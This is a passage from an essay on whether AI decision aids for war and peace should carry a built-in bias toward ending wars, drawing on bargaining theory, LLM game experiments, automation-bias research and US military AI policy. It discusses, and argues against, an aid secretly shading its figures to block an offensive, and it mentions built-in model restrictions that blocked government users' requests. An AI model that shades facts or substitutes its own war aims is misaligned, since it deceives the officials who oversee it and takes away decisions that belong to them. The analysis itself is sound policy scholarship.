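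Conceding more can also make war more likely if it strengthens the enemy. Jackson and Morelli (2007), in *Political Bias and War*, describe two equally rich countries, one with an aggressive leader. The other would pay up to a tenth of its wealth to avoid a war. A payment of 8% buys peace if it barely changes the balance of power. But if a payment of 10% raises the aggressor's chance of winning from 50% to 75%, the aggressor will take the money and attack anyway. Finland had a similar worry in 1939, when Stalin demanded some tiny islands that he seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. Fearon notes that the Finns refused largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more. Their refusal led to a damaging war, so either choice was dangerous, but an aid that only gave extra weight to the harm of fighting would have overlooked the danger of conceding.

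### When the enemy has to guess

So far, B has known exactly how much A wants to avoid war. Governments usually hide this, so the side making an offer has to choose between a generous one, which is more likely to prevent war, and a stingy one, which leaves it better off if the other side accepts. Powell calls this a risk-return trade-off. Fearon worked out the best demand for a country that can make only one and does not know the other's costs of fighting.

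Suppose B makes the offer and knows only that A's cost of war is somewhere between 0 and 0.20, with every value equally likely. B offers A 0.60 minus a discount d. An unbiased A refuses if its cost is smaller than d, which has a probability of d/0.20. B keeps 0.40 + d if A accepts and can expect 0.25 from war, so its expected result is

(1 − d/0.20)(0.40 + d) + (d/0.20) × 0.25.

This is highest when d = 0.025. B therefore offers 0.575 and runs a 12.5% risk of war.

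If B knows that A's aid has λ = 0.5, B expects A to refuse only when 1.5 times A's cost is less than d, which has a probability of d/0.30. B's best discount is then 0.075, so it offers 0.525. The risk of war is 0.075/0.30 = 25%, twice the risk without the bias. The bias makes A less likely to refuse any given offer, but B lowers its offer so much that war becomes more likely overall.

This result does not depend on the particular numbers. Under Fearon's assumptions, multiplying A's costs by 1.5 changes the risk of war exactly as if B's costs had been divided by 1.5, and B takes more risks when it minds war less. The assumptions do matter, though, and they include some chance that A hardly minds war at all. If B were sure that A's cost was between 0.05 and 0.15, it would make a safe offer with or without the bias, and A would lose some territory to the bias but there would be no war.

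### Secret and mutual bias

The effect of the bias depends on whether B knows about it and whether B has one too. The table uses the same example, and its last column shows what the result is worth by A's own weights, without the bias.

| A's aid | B's offer to A | Risk of war | Average value to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 0.575 | 12.5% | 0.577 |
| λ = 0.5, and B knows | 0.525 | 25% | 0.538 |
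| λ = 0.5, but B does not know | 0.575 | 8.3% | 0.576 |
| λ = 0.5 on both sides, and both know | 0.563 | 12.5% | 0.566 |

A secret bias looks best for preventing war. B makes the same offer it would make to an unbiased A, and A is more likely to accept it, so the risk of war falls by a third and A loses almost nothing.

But the bias would be hard to keep secret. Armed forces increasingly use commercial models, and B may be able to buy the one A uses. If researchers can collect 380,000 answers about invented crises, B's intelligence service can too, and it can look for the point where the advice changes from "continue" to "stop". B would not see A's system prompt or any private fine-tuning, but it could also learn from the terms A accepted in earlier disputes.

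Denying the bias would not help, because B would discount the denial. Fearon shows that an announcement changes neither the opponent's demand nor the risk of war if the speaker loses nothing by making it. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned Germany that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but Germany's secretary of state had already told his ambassador in London to expect "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

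Secrecy also prevents outside checks. A parliament cannot object to a bias weight λ it doesn't know about, and independent testers cannot tell whether the aid works as intended without knowing the weight the government intended. A government could show the weight to a few auditors with security clearance, but everyone else would have to trust them, and each person who knew it would make a leak more likely. Publishing the weight would let A's citizens correct a bad choice, but would also let B exploit it.

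A bias on both sides removes most of B's advantage. If B's aid also has λ = 0.5, the most B will concede rises from 0.75 to 0.825. Meeting in the middle would then give A 0.638, slightly more than it got when neither side was biased. But when B has to guess A's costs, the risk of war only returns to 12.5%, the same as with no bias. A mutual bias is more useful against overconfidence, because the two sides' estimates of A's chances can differ by up to 0.375, instead of 0.25, before a deal becomes impossible.

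Each side would still get better terms by dropping its bias while the other kept its own. A treaty requiring both sides to keep the bias would therefore need inspections, and neither side would want the other to examine its military software.

### If the leader can overrule the aid

A decision aid only advises, so B also has to guess whether A's leader will listen. Suppose again that B knows A's cost is 0.10. It can offer 0.50, which the leader will accept with or without the aid, and keep the other 0.50. Or it can offer 0.45. It will then keep 0.55 if the leader follows the aid, but if the leader overrules it they will fight, which is worth 0.25 to B. If the leader follows the aid with probability q, the lower offer is better for B when

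0.55q + 0.25(1 − q) > 0.50,

or when q is above five sixths. If B expects the leader to overrule the aid more than one time in six, it will offer 0.50, and the bias costs A nothing.

If A's leader overrules the aid only one time in ten, B will offer 0.45, so A gets worse terms nine times in ten and a war the tenth time. Automation bias would therefore weaken A's bargaining position as well as its leader's judgement. To protect itself, A would need a visible record of rejecting the aid's advice when the terms were poor.

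### Tying one's hands

A bias toward ending wars makes it easier for A to concede, but in the classic theory of bargaining, a side can gain by making it harder to concede. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, gives the example of a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house. The buyer could make an enforceable bet with a third party, forfeiting $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. The seller must then accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The buyer gains by giving up the option to pay more, but only if the seller knows about the bet and cannot get it cancelled.

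Schelling describes two ways of using an agent for the same purpose. One is to give the agent instructions that are hard to change, as when a law binds American negotiators and Congress will not meet again in time to amend it. The other is to use an agent with its own reasons to be stubborn. An insurance company, for example, can threaten to sue more convincingly than a driver can because it has a reputation to protect in later cases.

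A could use the first method to protect itself while keeping its biased aid. Suppose its parliament passes a law against accepting less than 0.55. If B believes the law will hold, it gains nothing by offering 0.45, even if the aid would recommend accepting. The law could also block a sensible peace. If A's chance of winning fell to 0.35 during the war, B would concede at most 0.50, and the two sides would have to keep fighting until parliament changed the law.

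Jackson and Morelli's model supports choosing a tough agent. They measure a leader's bias by how heavily the leader weighs the gains from war against the losses, compared with the country as a whole. An unbiased leader scores 1, and λ = 0.5 corresponds to a score of about two thirds. In one example, two countries each have a wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning. War costs each side 10, and the winner takes 40 from the loser. On average, each country would lose 10 by fighting, so an unbiased leader would pay up to 10 to avoid it. A leader with a bias of 3 wants to fight but will accept 10 to stay at peace. That leader's country can therefore collect 10 from an unbiased neighbour without fighting.

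When countries can make concessions and keep their promises, Jackson and Morelli find that a country never does better with a leader whose bias is below 1 than with an unbiased one. *Bargaining with a biased autocrat* (Krainin and Slinkman, 2017) extends the model to leaders who stay in power for a long time, and finds that a country that can choose its leader will always choose one who is biased toward war. This is a strong argument against λ, but it assumes that concessions are possible. When they aren't, the only decision is whether to fight, and Jackson and Morelli find that an unbiased leader is then best.

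### When toughness brings on the war

If both countries in Jackson and Morelli's example choose a leader with a bias of 3, war is unavoidable. Even one tough leader can cause a war if nobody knows in advance how much the winner will take. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the winner will take 40 and a 10% chance that it will take 60. At the higher stakes, a leader with a bias of 3 demands more than the 10 the neighbour is willing to pay, so the two countries fight. A leader with a bias of 2 always settles, for 5 at the lower stakes and 10 at the higher ones.

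The country's expected payoff is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 with the tougher leader and 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 10 = 5.5 with the milder one. By its own weights, it does better with the tougher leader, even though that leader will start a pointless war one time in ten. Someone who also counted the other country's losses would choose the milder one.

Schelling saw a similar danger when both sides commit themselves to a demand. If two people bargain by letter and each signs a final demand before the other's arrives, they can end up bound to incompatible positions. In the territorial example, a law in A against taking less than 0.65 and a law in B against giving more than 0.60 would rule out every settlement, although both sides prefer any split between 0.50 and 0.75 to war. Dutta (2023), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, models bargainers who are bound to their demands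 by what they would lose if they backed down. Those who are familiar with each other agree immediately, but other outcomes involve delay, which in a war would mean more deaths.

Payne found something similar in his simulated nuclear crises, although the rules rewarded escalation. Conflicts escalated faster when both sides had a reputation for doing what they said. A country that chose a tough aid to deter its enemy should consider that the enemy might have chosen one for the same reason.

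### Cooperative models in a hostile population

Payne had earlier used the prisoner's dilemma to test how cooperative models fare among ruthless opponents. In this game, two players simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting always scores more in a single round, but in a longer match the other player can punish it.

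*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) reports on seven tournaments in which the models made almost 32,000 decisions. Most tournaments began with 24 players: two copies each of an OpenAI model, a Google Gemini model and ten simple programs. Each tournament had five phases, and after every phase but the last, strategies that had scored well gained copies and weak ones lost them. The researchers also varied the chance that a match would end after each round, and told the models what that chance was. The results below are for the more advanced pair of models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

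| Chance of the match ending after each round | OpenAI: moves that were cooperative | OpenAI: copies at start and end | Gemini: moves that were cooperative | Gemini: copies at start and end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87.6% | 2, 3 | 85.2% | 2, 2 |
| 25% | 87.1% | 2, 2 | 76.8% | 2, 2 |
| 75% | 95.7% | 2, 0 | 2.2% | 2, 16 |

When matches were likely to last, the more cooperative OpenAI model did slightly better than Gemini. When matches averaged little more than one round, Gemini switched to defecting almost every time, while the OpenAI model became even more cooperative and died out. An aid that recommended restraint whatever the enemy did could fail in the same way, as GPT-5.2's restraint did in Payne's open-ended nuclear crises.

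The extinction makes the difference between the two models look larger than it was. Gemini averaged 2.207 points a move and OpenAI 2.171, but the rule for making copies squared each strategy's score relative to the average, which magnified small differences. Countries don't multiply this way, and a government should care more about its own result than about whether a rival does slightly better.

Payne and Alloui-Cros also ran each set of conditions only once. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) argues that such results need testing under different prompts. Its prisoner's dilemma experiment keeps the payoffs fixed but changes how the prompt describes the players, presents the rules and records past moves.

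Newer models seem less naive. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on the prisoner's dilemma and three similar games, and all six consistently defected when they played a game only once. It then tested four ways to encourage cooperation. Enforceable contracts and a trusted mediator worked best. Repeating the game also helped, but much less when the models kept changing partners.

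Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, had four recent models write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, then simulated populations of 12 players until one attitude had taken over. When the three attitudes started in equal numbers, cooperation was the most common winner in ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt. The hardest test started with eight aggressive players, 67% of the population, and reversed 10% of all moves at random. Aggression then took over in 52% to 77% of runs, depending on the combination. Its win rate exceeded its starting share of the population in only three of the twelve combinations.

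These cooperative strategies survived because they cooperated selectively. With a standard prompt and no random errors, the ones GPT-5.4 Mini wrote cooperated with each other every time, but with aggressive players only 2.6% of the time. This suggests that a decision aid could favour peace without becoming easy to exploit, provided its restraint depends on what the enemy does.

### Restraint with conditions

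The best-known conditional rule for the prisoner's dilemma is tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. A decision aid could follow a similar rule by applying λ = 0.5 while the enemy keeps to a truce and λ = 0 after a serious attack. In the territorial example, A could still lose up to 0.05 of the territory because of the bias, but B would have to hold its fire to gain it. A benefits if it values that restraint at more than 0.05.

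In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) explains why a rule like this has to reward restraint as well as punish attack. In one of his examples, a player who defies a threat and is punished gets 1. If the other side would punish the player anyway, complying brings 0, so the threat fails. If the other side promises not to punish a player who complies, complying brings 4 and the threat works. Similarly, an enemy that expects an offensive whether or not it stops shelling has no reason to stop.

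Mistakes are a serious problem for conditional rules. If two players both use tit for tat and one defects by accident, they take turns punishing each other until the match ends or another accident stops them. A stray shell could start the same cycle during a truce. Generous tit for tat forgives a defection 10% of the time, which allows an average of nine retaliations after a single mistake. If it forgives 30% of the time, the average falls to between two and three, but a hostile enemy could get away with more. Random errors helped aggression in all twelve of Zúñiga Bolívar's combinations when the three attitudes started in equal numbers.

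Conditional rules also need later rounds in which to reward or punish. When matches were 75% likely to end after each round, tit for tat and the OpenAI model died out, and only Gemini and a variant of tit for tat that defects first survived. Schelling suggests dividing one large act of trust into many small ones, so that neither side risks much at any step. For instance, two armies could pull back their artillery a few kilometres at a time, and the aid could drop its bias as soon as the enemy missed a step.

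### A bias only for the most destructive wars

Another reply is to apply the extra weight only above a certain level of destruction. Suppose the aid counts A's losses normally up to 0.15 and multiplies only the part above that by 1.5. In the ordinary war, where A loses 0.10, the least A will accept stays at 0.50 and B gains nothing. The bias would matter only in a war destructive enough to threaten A's cities.

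Such a limit can hold. Payne reports that the models in his nuclear crises used battlefield nuclear weapons freely but chose to attack population centres on a large scale only once. But B would learn that it could act just below the limit without triggering the bias, and it would gain more by threatening to exceed it. If B can threaten to raise A's cost from 0.10 to 0.30, the least an unbiased A will accept falls from 0.50 to 0.30. With the bias, the aid counts the higher cost as 0.15 + 1.5 × 0.15 = 0.375, so A's minimum falls to 0.225, a drop over a third larger than without the bias.

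An ordinary λ has the same fault. With λ = 0.5, every additional 0.10 of harm that B does to A's people lowers A's minimum by 0.15 instead of 0.10, so B gains 50% more from the same harm. The aid could avoid this by giving extra weight only to the harm that A's own forces would do. B could then no longer increase the effect of the bias by bombing A's cities, but it could still do so by placing its guns among its own civilians.

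## Honest advice and who sets the aim

Even if a bias toward ending wars did more good than harm, someone would have to decide to build it in. If a software company decides, it takes over part of a choice that belongs, in a democracy, to elected leaders. If the leaders don't know about the bias, the aid also misleads them. The company could prevent this by disclosing the bias, but it would still have made that part of the choice.

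### The right to be wrong

In *Armed Servants* (2003), a book about how democracies control their armies, the political scientist Peter Feaver argues that civilian leaders have "a right to be wrong". Generals usually know more about war than politicians, but voters can remove the politicians. Officers should therefore give honest advice and then carry out the decision, even one they think is foolish. Feaver also describes ways officers evade this duty, such as exaggerating what an operation would require so that leaders drop it. An aid that skewed its figures to prevent an offensive would be doing the same thing.

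The principle also protects leaders who want peace. In March 1951 President Truman was preparing to announce that he was ready to discuss a ceasefire in Korea. General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the UN forces and wanted a wider war, knew of the plan and publicly threatened China. Truman shelved the announcement and dismissed MacArthur the next month. By Feaver's standard, a hidden bias toward fighting is as objectionable as one toward stopping.

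Advisers can still have opinions. A general who tells the minister "I would stop here" leaves the decision with the minister, who knows the general's record, can ask for reasons and can appoint someone else. But ministers do not appoint the people who train a model. The same model may also advise a hundred thousand users at once, so its bias pushes them all the same way, whereas the opinions of many officers partly cancel out.

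The argument from authority relies on voters being able to remove their leaders, so it gives little support to a dictator fighting a war of conquest. Even an elected government has no mandate from the foreigners its army kills. That may be a reason to give their deaths more weight, but nobody elected the supplier, and a parliament or states acting by treaty would have a better claim to set that weight than a company's staff.

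### Weights that nobody declared

One reply is that every aid has built-in weights, so the choice is whether to declare them. In *We're Talking About Terms of Use, But the Issue is Embedded Judgment*, the blogger dbreunig (2026) argues that disputes about what a supplier lets an army do distract from the judgment embedded in the model, and that every AI company makes design choices that embed such judgment. The models that Jensen and colleagues tested differed widely in how readily they recommended nuclear threats, although no government had asked for those differences.

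Military buyers may also know less about these choices than the public does. Anthropic publishes a "constitution" describing the values it wants Claude to have, but wrote it for its general-access models. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, notes that Anthropic has acknowledged the constitution does not govern military deployments.

The reply is right that an aid won't apply the minister's weights just because its developers didn't address the subject, but that doesn't entitle a supplier to add whatever bias it prefers. A buyer can measure a model's accidental bias and try to correct it. Publishing a set of values also doesn't settle who is responsible for them. Klaassen and Schroeder (2026) argue in *The Code Is Not the Law* that Anthropic's constitutional language may obscure who has the power to shape the model and who is accountable for it.

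### Why the facts have to stay honest

The minister can recover the true figures if the aid applies an open weight, but not if it shades them. Even suspecting the aid of shading can do damage. Suppose a minister believes that the aid divides every chance of success by 1.5. When it reports a 40% chance for the attack on the rail junction, the minister corrects this to 60%. If the aid was honest, the minister now overestimates the chance of success and may accept far too many casualties.

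Shading can also build up as reports pass through an organisation. Suppose the aids at a brigade, a corps and the defence ministry each multiply the cost of an attack by 1.5 and pass on the result as a plain estimate. A true cost of 30 becomes 45, then 67.5, then about 101. The junction is worth 100, so the ministry's aid would recommend against an attack that was certain to succeed. To prevent this, each level should pass on the unweighted cost and show any weight separately.

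A few false numbers might be justified in a single case if they saved thousands of lives, as a supplier might argue. But the minister also needs the aid to judge whether a truce will hold, how many monitors it needs and whether the enemy is rearming. If people discover that the aid gave false numbers to stop an offensive, they are unlikely to trust its advice that a ceasefire is safe.

### When biased advice is worth more

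An openly biased adviser can sometimes be more useful than a neutral one. Calvert (1985), in *The value of biased information*, showed this for a rational decision-maker who receives imperfect advice, such as a bare recommendation that summarises complicated evidence. If an adviser known to favour stopping recommends fighting on, the evidence for fighting on was probably strong enough to overcome the bias.

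Suppose an offensive gains 70 if it succeeds (100 for the junction minus 30 for mounting the attack) and loses 30 if it fails. It is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 30%. Three aids use the same imperfect evidence, and each gives a one-word verdict, "continue" or "stop". The second and third columns show how often each aid recommends continuing. The last two show what a minister who knows these rates should believe after hearing the verdict.

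| Aid | "Continue" if the attack would succeed | "Continue" if it would fail | Doubtful minister (8% before) after "continue" | Confident minister (70% before) after "stop" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 80% | 20% | 26% | 37% |
| Biased toward ending | 50% | 5% | 47% | 55% |
| Biased toward fighting | 95% | 50% | 14% | 19% |

The doubtful minister thinks that 80 of every 1,000 such offensives would succeed and 920 would fail. The unbiased aid recommends continuing for 64 of the successes and 184 of the failures, so its recommendation to continue raises the minister's estimate of success only to 64 in 248, or 26%. The minister still decides against the attack. The aid biased toward ending recommends continuing for 40 of the successes and 46 of the failures. Its recommendation to continue raises the estimate to 40 in 86, or 47%, so the minister attacks.

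This argument for a bias toward ending wars is weaker than it first appears. The ministers who most need correcting are those too eager to fight, and a confident minister expects an aid that favours stopping to recommend stopping. Its verdict therefore lowers their estimate only from 70% to 55%, and they attack anyway. In the table, only a "stop" from the aid that favours fighting changes their mind.

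Lyndon Johnson had an adviser of this kind in Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who had supported the war in Vietnam. Most of a group of senior advisers had backed Johnson's policy in November 1967, but in March 1968 Acheson and most of the others told him that the United States should begin to disengage. Within a week Johnson restricted the bombing of North Vietnam and offered talks. He was also facing a damaging enemy offensive and a revolt in his own party, so nobody can say how much the advice mattered. But he would have learned little from the same advice if it had come from someone who had always opposed the war.

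Calvert concluded that a rational decision-maker should sometimes seek advice from people with the same leaning. Myers (1998) applied the argument to foreign policy in *When biased advice is a good thing* and suggested that unexpected advice from a biased source is particularly valuable to leaders who will have to answer for their mistakes.

A biased aid helps only if the minister knows about the bias. Suppose a minister puts the chance of success at 50% and wrongly thinks that the aid biased toward ending the war is neutral. After a "stop" verdict, the minister lowers the estimate to 20% and cancels the attack. The correct estimate, allowing for the bias, is 34%, which is high enough to make the attack worthwhile. The benefit also disappears if the aid reports its full estimate instead of a verdict, because the minister can then apply their own weights to it.

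### How far people follow a machine

A minister who simply obeys the aid won't notice that one recommendation is more surprising than another. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka and colleagues had students perform a simulated flying task. Students without a computer aid responded to 97% of the events that needed a response, while those whose aid failed to flag the events responded to 59%. When the aid wrongly told students to act, they did so about 65% of the time, even though other instruments showed it was wrong. Kate Goddard and colleagues' 2012 review of mostly medical research found that wrong computer advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%.

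But people don't always defer to machines. In experiments in the Netherlands, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) found no sign that people followed an algorithm's advice more readily than a human expert's. In one experiment, people were more likely to accept advice from either source when it matched a stereotype they might already hold. A hawkish minister might similarly follow the aid when it recommends an attack and ignore it when it recommends a truce.

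Nobody has run such experiments on ministers deciding whether to end a war. Ministers have days rather than seconds, other advisers, and often strong opinions, so they may defer less than a student in a simulated cockpit. The junior officials who draft their options are probably more exposed. If those officials accept the aid's ranking and delete its sources, the bias reaches the minister as the staff's opinion.

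Leaders can also defer to a decision aid on purpose. Erskine and Miller worry that machines that appear to reason may tempt leaders to hand over responsibility for their decisions. A leader who wants to stop an unpopular war could blame the aid for the concessions, which might make peace easier. But another leader could blame it for a massacre, and voters can't hold anyone to account if officials treat the aid as the decision-maker.

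### What the American rules allow

The US government has written most about political bias in the models it buys. The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order of July 2025, requires agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. According to *President Trump Signs Executive Orders on AI*, a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, models must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and they must be neutral and nonpartisan. Developers may not deliberately encode partisan or ideological judgments in a model's answers.

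The order makes an exception for judgments that the user prompts or can readily see, so a weight that the minister sets would be allowed, even if somebody called it ideological. A supplier's hidden weight might break the order, but the order's main example of ideology is "diversity, equity, and inclusion", and it isn't clear that a view about casualties would count. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), guidance from the White House budget office (OMB), puts the order into practice. GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight* also mentions the exception for explicit prompts. ETO AGORA's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025) notes that the order also allows exceptions for national security systems.

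The Department of War's January 2026 strategy for military AI prohibits models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with "objectively truthful responses". That wording clearly covers shading, but it may not cover an open weight, which doesn't alter the facts. The strategy also gave officials 90 days to set benchmarks for objectivity, and an expert quoted in the R Street Institute's *Tech leader* called that deadline unrealistic. Such a benchmark could check a forecast against events, but events can't establish how much weight a minister should give to 3,000 deaths.

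The strategy rejects supplier limits on lawful military uses and requires contracts to permit "any lawful use". A model would conflict with this rule if it refused to plan another offensive, but not if it drafted the plan and recommended a truce. The department also wants to deploy new models within 30 days of their public release, so a new model could replace the old one just as an army learns to allow for the old one's bias.

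In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) went further by barring national security agencies from developing or using AI to "embed ideological bias". It also requires them to ensure that no company can materially change a system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. A supplier that secretly added a bias weight in an update would break that rule. But the memorandum also requires AI to be "steerable", meaning that people can shape its behaviour to pursue a given set of objectives. A government that wanted an aid to favour peace could cite this requirement.

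### The dispute with Anthropic

The biggest dispute over supplier limits was about weapons and surveillance. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Department of War asked Anthropic in late 2025 to remove all its restrictions on military use of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told the company that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said publicly that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but he kept the two bans. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk.

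Officials also objected to the values inside the model, and the same objection would apply directly to a bias toward ending wars. Gizmodo's *The Pentagon Claims That Anthropic's Soul Creates a Supply Chain Risk* quotes Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, objecting to "a different policy preference that is baked into the model". Michael had also warned in a memo that Claude could contain "hidden biases".

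Two courts reached different results under different laws. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against a critic. The court observed that Anthropic could not change Claude after deployment or see the military's prompts, and that the government had not explained why testing would miss hidden biases. In September the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), upheld a separate exclusion of Claude from the department's supply chain. The judges relied partly on restrictions built into Claude that had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked.

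*Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority also held that the president and the secretary of war must decide how to balance the competing risks. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the judges for relying on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely.

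Neither ruling decides whether an aid may favour peace. An aid that recommends a truce still does the task, unlike a model that refuses. But the appeals court also gave weight to the department's uncertainty about whether Claude would work as intended, and an undisclosed preference would create the same uncertainty. The California court accepted that the department is free to choose its supplier, so a company that insisted on its own bias weight could lose the sale.

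The department can also choose among models. Fudan University argues that using several suppliers at once weakens each one's power to enforce its limits. Using several would also weaken a built-in bias towards ending wars, because if one aid recommended a truce, officials could ask others until they got the answer they wanted.

### Other governments and the Red Cross

NATO's principles for the responsible use of AI, which the allies adopted in 2021, call for steps to minimise "unintended bias". The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than fifty states endorsed, uses the same phrase. That phrase does not cover a deliberate bias weight. NATO also asks for AI that people can understand and trace, a requirement that such a weight could satisfy only if it were disclosed. The European Union's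 AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it leaves the matter to each government.

The International Committee of the Red Cross is mainly concerned that people keep control of life-and-death decisions. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Armed Conflict* (2019), it argues that AI decision aids should support human judgment, not replace it. The laws of war, which it promotes, apply equally to both sides, whoever is in the right, and do not determine when a government must make peace. A minister can choose a weight without contradicting this position, provided that nobody treats the aid's recommendation as an order.

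The table applies the written rules to three kinds of aid. The entries are interpretations, since no court has ruled on such an aid.

| Rule | Weight set by the user | Supplier's hidden weight | Shaded facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House order, July 2025 | Allowed | Barred if ideological | Barred |
| Department of War strategy, January 2026 | Probably allowed | Barred if it makes answers less truthful | Barred |
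| White House memorandum, June 2026 | Probably allowed | Barred if ideological or added without approval | Barred if ideological |
| NATO principles, 2021 | Allowed | Hard to reconcile with traceability | Hard to reconcile with traceability |

### Designs that leave the aim with the minister

A government can make sure that peace gets a hearing without letting a supplier choose its war aims. The most direct way is for the minister to set λ. Better still, the aid can apply no weight and report the value of λ at which its advice would change, which is

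λ = pV/C − 1.

This was one third for the rail junction. If the chance of success could be from 35% to 45%, the figure is between one sixth and one half. The minister can apply whatever weight they like.

This design does not restrain a leader who wants to keep fighting for personal reasons. If the aid applies a weight, a busy minister may leave the supplier's default in place, which would leave the choice to the supplier. Parliament could require ministers to choose a weight before a war and explain any later change, although an enemy who saw the record could exploit it.

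A second design requires every list of options to include the best available way to end the war, though the aid can still rank it last. This requirement does not change the facts or the weights, and none of the rules above forbids it. In the earlier example, the truce that the aid left out was worth 5 units more to the minister than the attack. If such a truce is available in one case in five, listing it is worth an average of 0.2 × 5 = 1 unit per decision.

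The aid might offer a token peace option that nobody could accept. Henry Kissinger joked that officials who want to continue a policy offer the president a choice of nuclear war, the present policy or surrender. To avoid this, the aid should have to state the terms of the proposed peace, why the enemy might accept them and what would happen if the enemy broke them. It should describe in the same detail the best plan for fighting on.

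The third design gives two aids the same facts and has one argue for stopping and the other for fighting on. In the Calvert example, these would be the aid biased toward ending and the one biased toward fighting. If they use the same evidence, they will disagree in 45% of cases where the attack would succeed and 45% of cases where it would fail, so the minister can't learn anything from a disagreement about whether the attack would succeed. When they agree, the evidence is strong. The table shows the average gain per decision compared with having no advice.

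| Minister's estimate before advice | Unbiased aid | Aid biased toward ending | Aid biased toward fighting | Both biased aids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0 | 1.4 | 0 | 1.4 |
| 30% | 12.6 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 70% | 0 | 0 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

The two biased aids help ministers at both extremes, whom the unbiased aid can't persuade. An undecided minister does better with the unbiased aid, which is still useful in cases where the two biased aids give different advice. A government that doesn't know what its next minister will believe has a reason to provide all three.

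Some experimental evidence supports letting models argue. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had two models defend opposite answers to questions about a story the judge had not read. Human judges picked the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without any help. But those questions had known answers. A debate about a truce is partly about values, and the more eloquent model could win it with the weaker case.

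Leaders can also learn to ignore an adviser they have appointed to disagree with them. George Ball, a senior official under Johnson, argued against escalation in Vietnam so regularly that colleagues came to treat him as the official devil's advocate. Johnson could feel that he had heard the other side, and the war grew anyway. A machine instructed to argue for peace would be even easier to dismiss, because everyone would know it could not argue for anything else.

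Adding an adviser may make the existing one less honest. Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025), in *The Choice of Political Advisors*, model a leader who can consult one or two advisers. In some cases the leader does better without an adviser who shares the leader's aims, because dropping that adviser keeps a better-informed but more biased one truthful. The problem arises when advisers choose what to reveal to get their way. An aid that only applies a published weight does not select facts to sway the decision, but a model trained to win arguments might learn to leave out inconvenient ones. Both aids should therefore use one set of estimates that neither can change.

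A cabinet with a week to consider a truce can read opposing briefs, but an officer with seconds to approve a strike has no time for them. For that officer, it would be more practical to apply limits that the cabinet had already agreed, such as a ban on strikes near where negotiators are meeting.

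## Building the preference into a model

A government that only wants to apply a published bias weight could do so with a few lines of ordinary software. The model would estimate the chance of success and the cost, and a separate program would apply the weight. The model would stay the same, and anyone could check the arithmetic. But much of what a minister gets from a decision aid is prose, such as a summary of reports, a list of options or a draft of terms. To make a model search harder for an acceptable end to a war when it writes these, developers have to change its instructions, its training or the calculations inside it.

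### Prompts and settings

The easiest change is to add a sentence to the prompt. Sebastian Elbaum and Jonathan Panter of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, tried this in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*. They used Rivera and colleagues' eight-nation game in its neutral version, which starts without a conflict. Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, played every nation. Each action had a score, from −2 for moves such as opening peace negotiations to 60 for nuclear escalation. Elbaum and Panter ran ten games under each set of conditions.

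| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | |
| Short summary of research on escalation | About 5.9 | 8% |
| Prompt to balance objectives and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Prompt to consider de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

The most effective prompt told the model to write down its private thoughts about de-escalation, in under 250 words, before choosing its actions. It eliminated nuclear actions, though there had been only about six in the ten unmodified games. Escalation slowed but did not stop, and the average escalation score on the last day was 6.5, compared with 11.1 in the unmodified games.

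Elbaum and Panter acknowledge that they did not measure whether the nations achieved their aims. A nation that protected its borders by patient diplomacy and one that gave away a province could have the same low score, so we don't know what the nations gave up through restraint. They also point out that escalation is sometimes the right choice. Because the games began in peacetime, the results are about keeping a conflict small and don't show whether the same prompt would help end a war.

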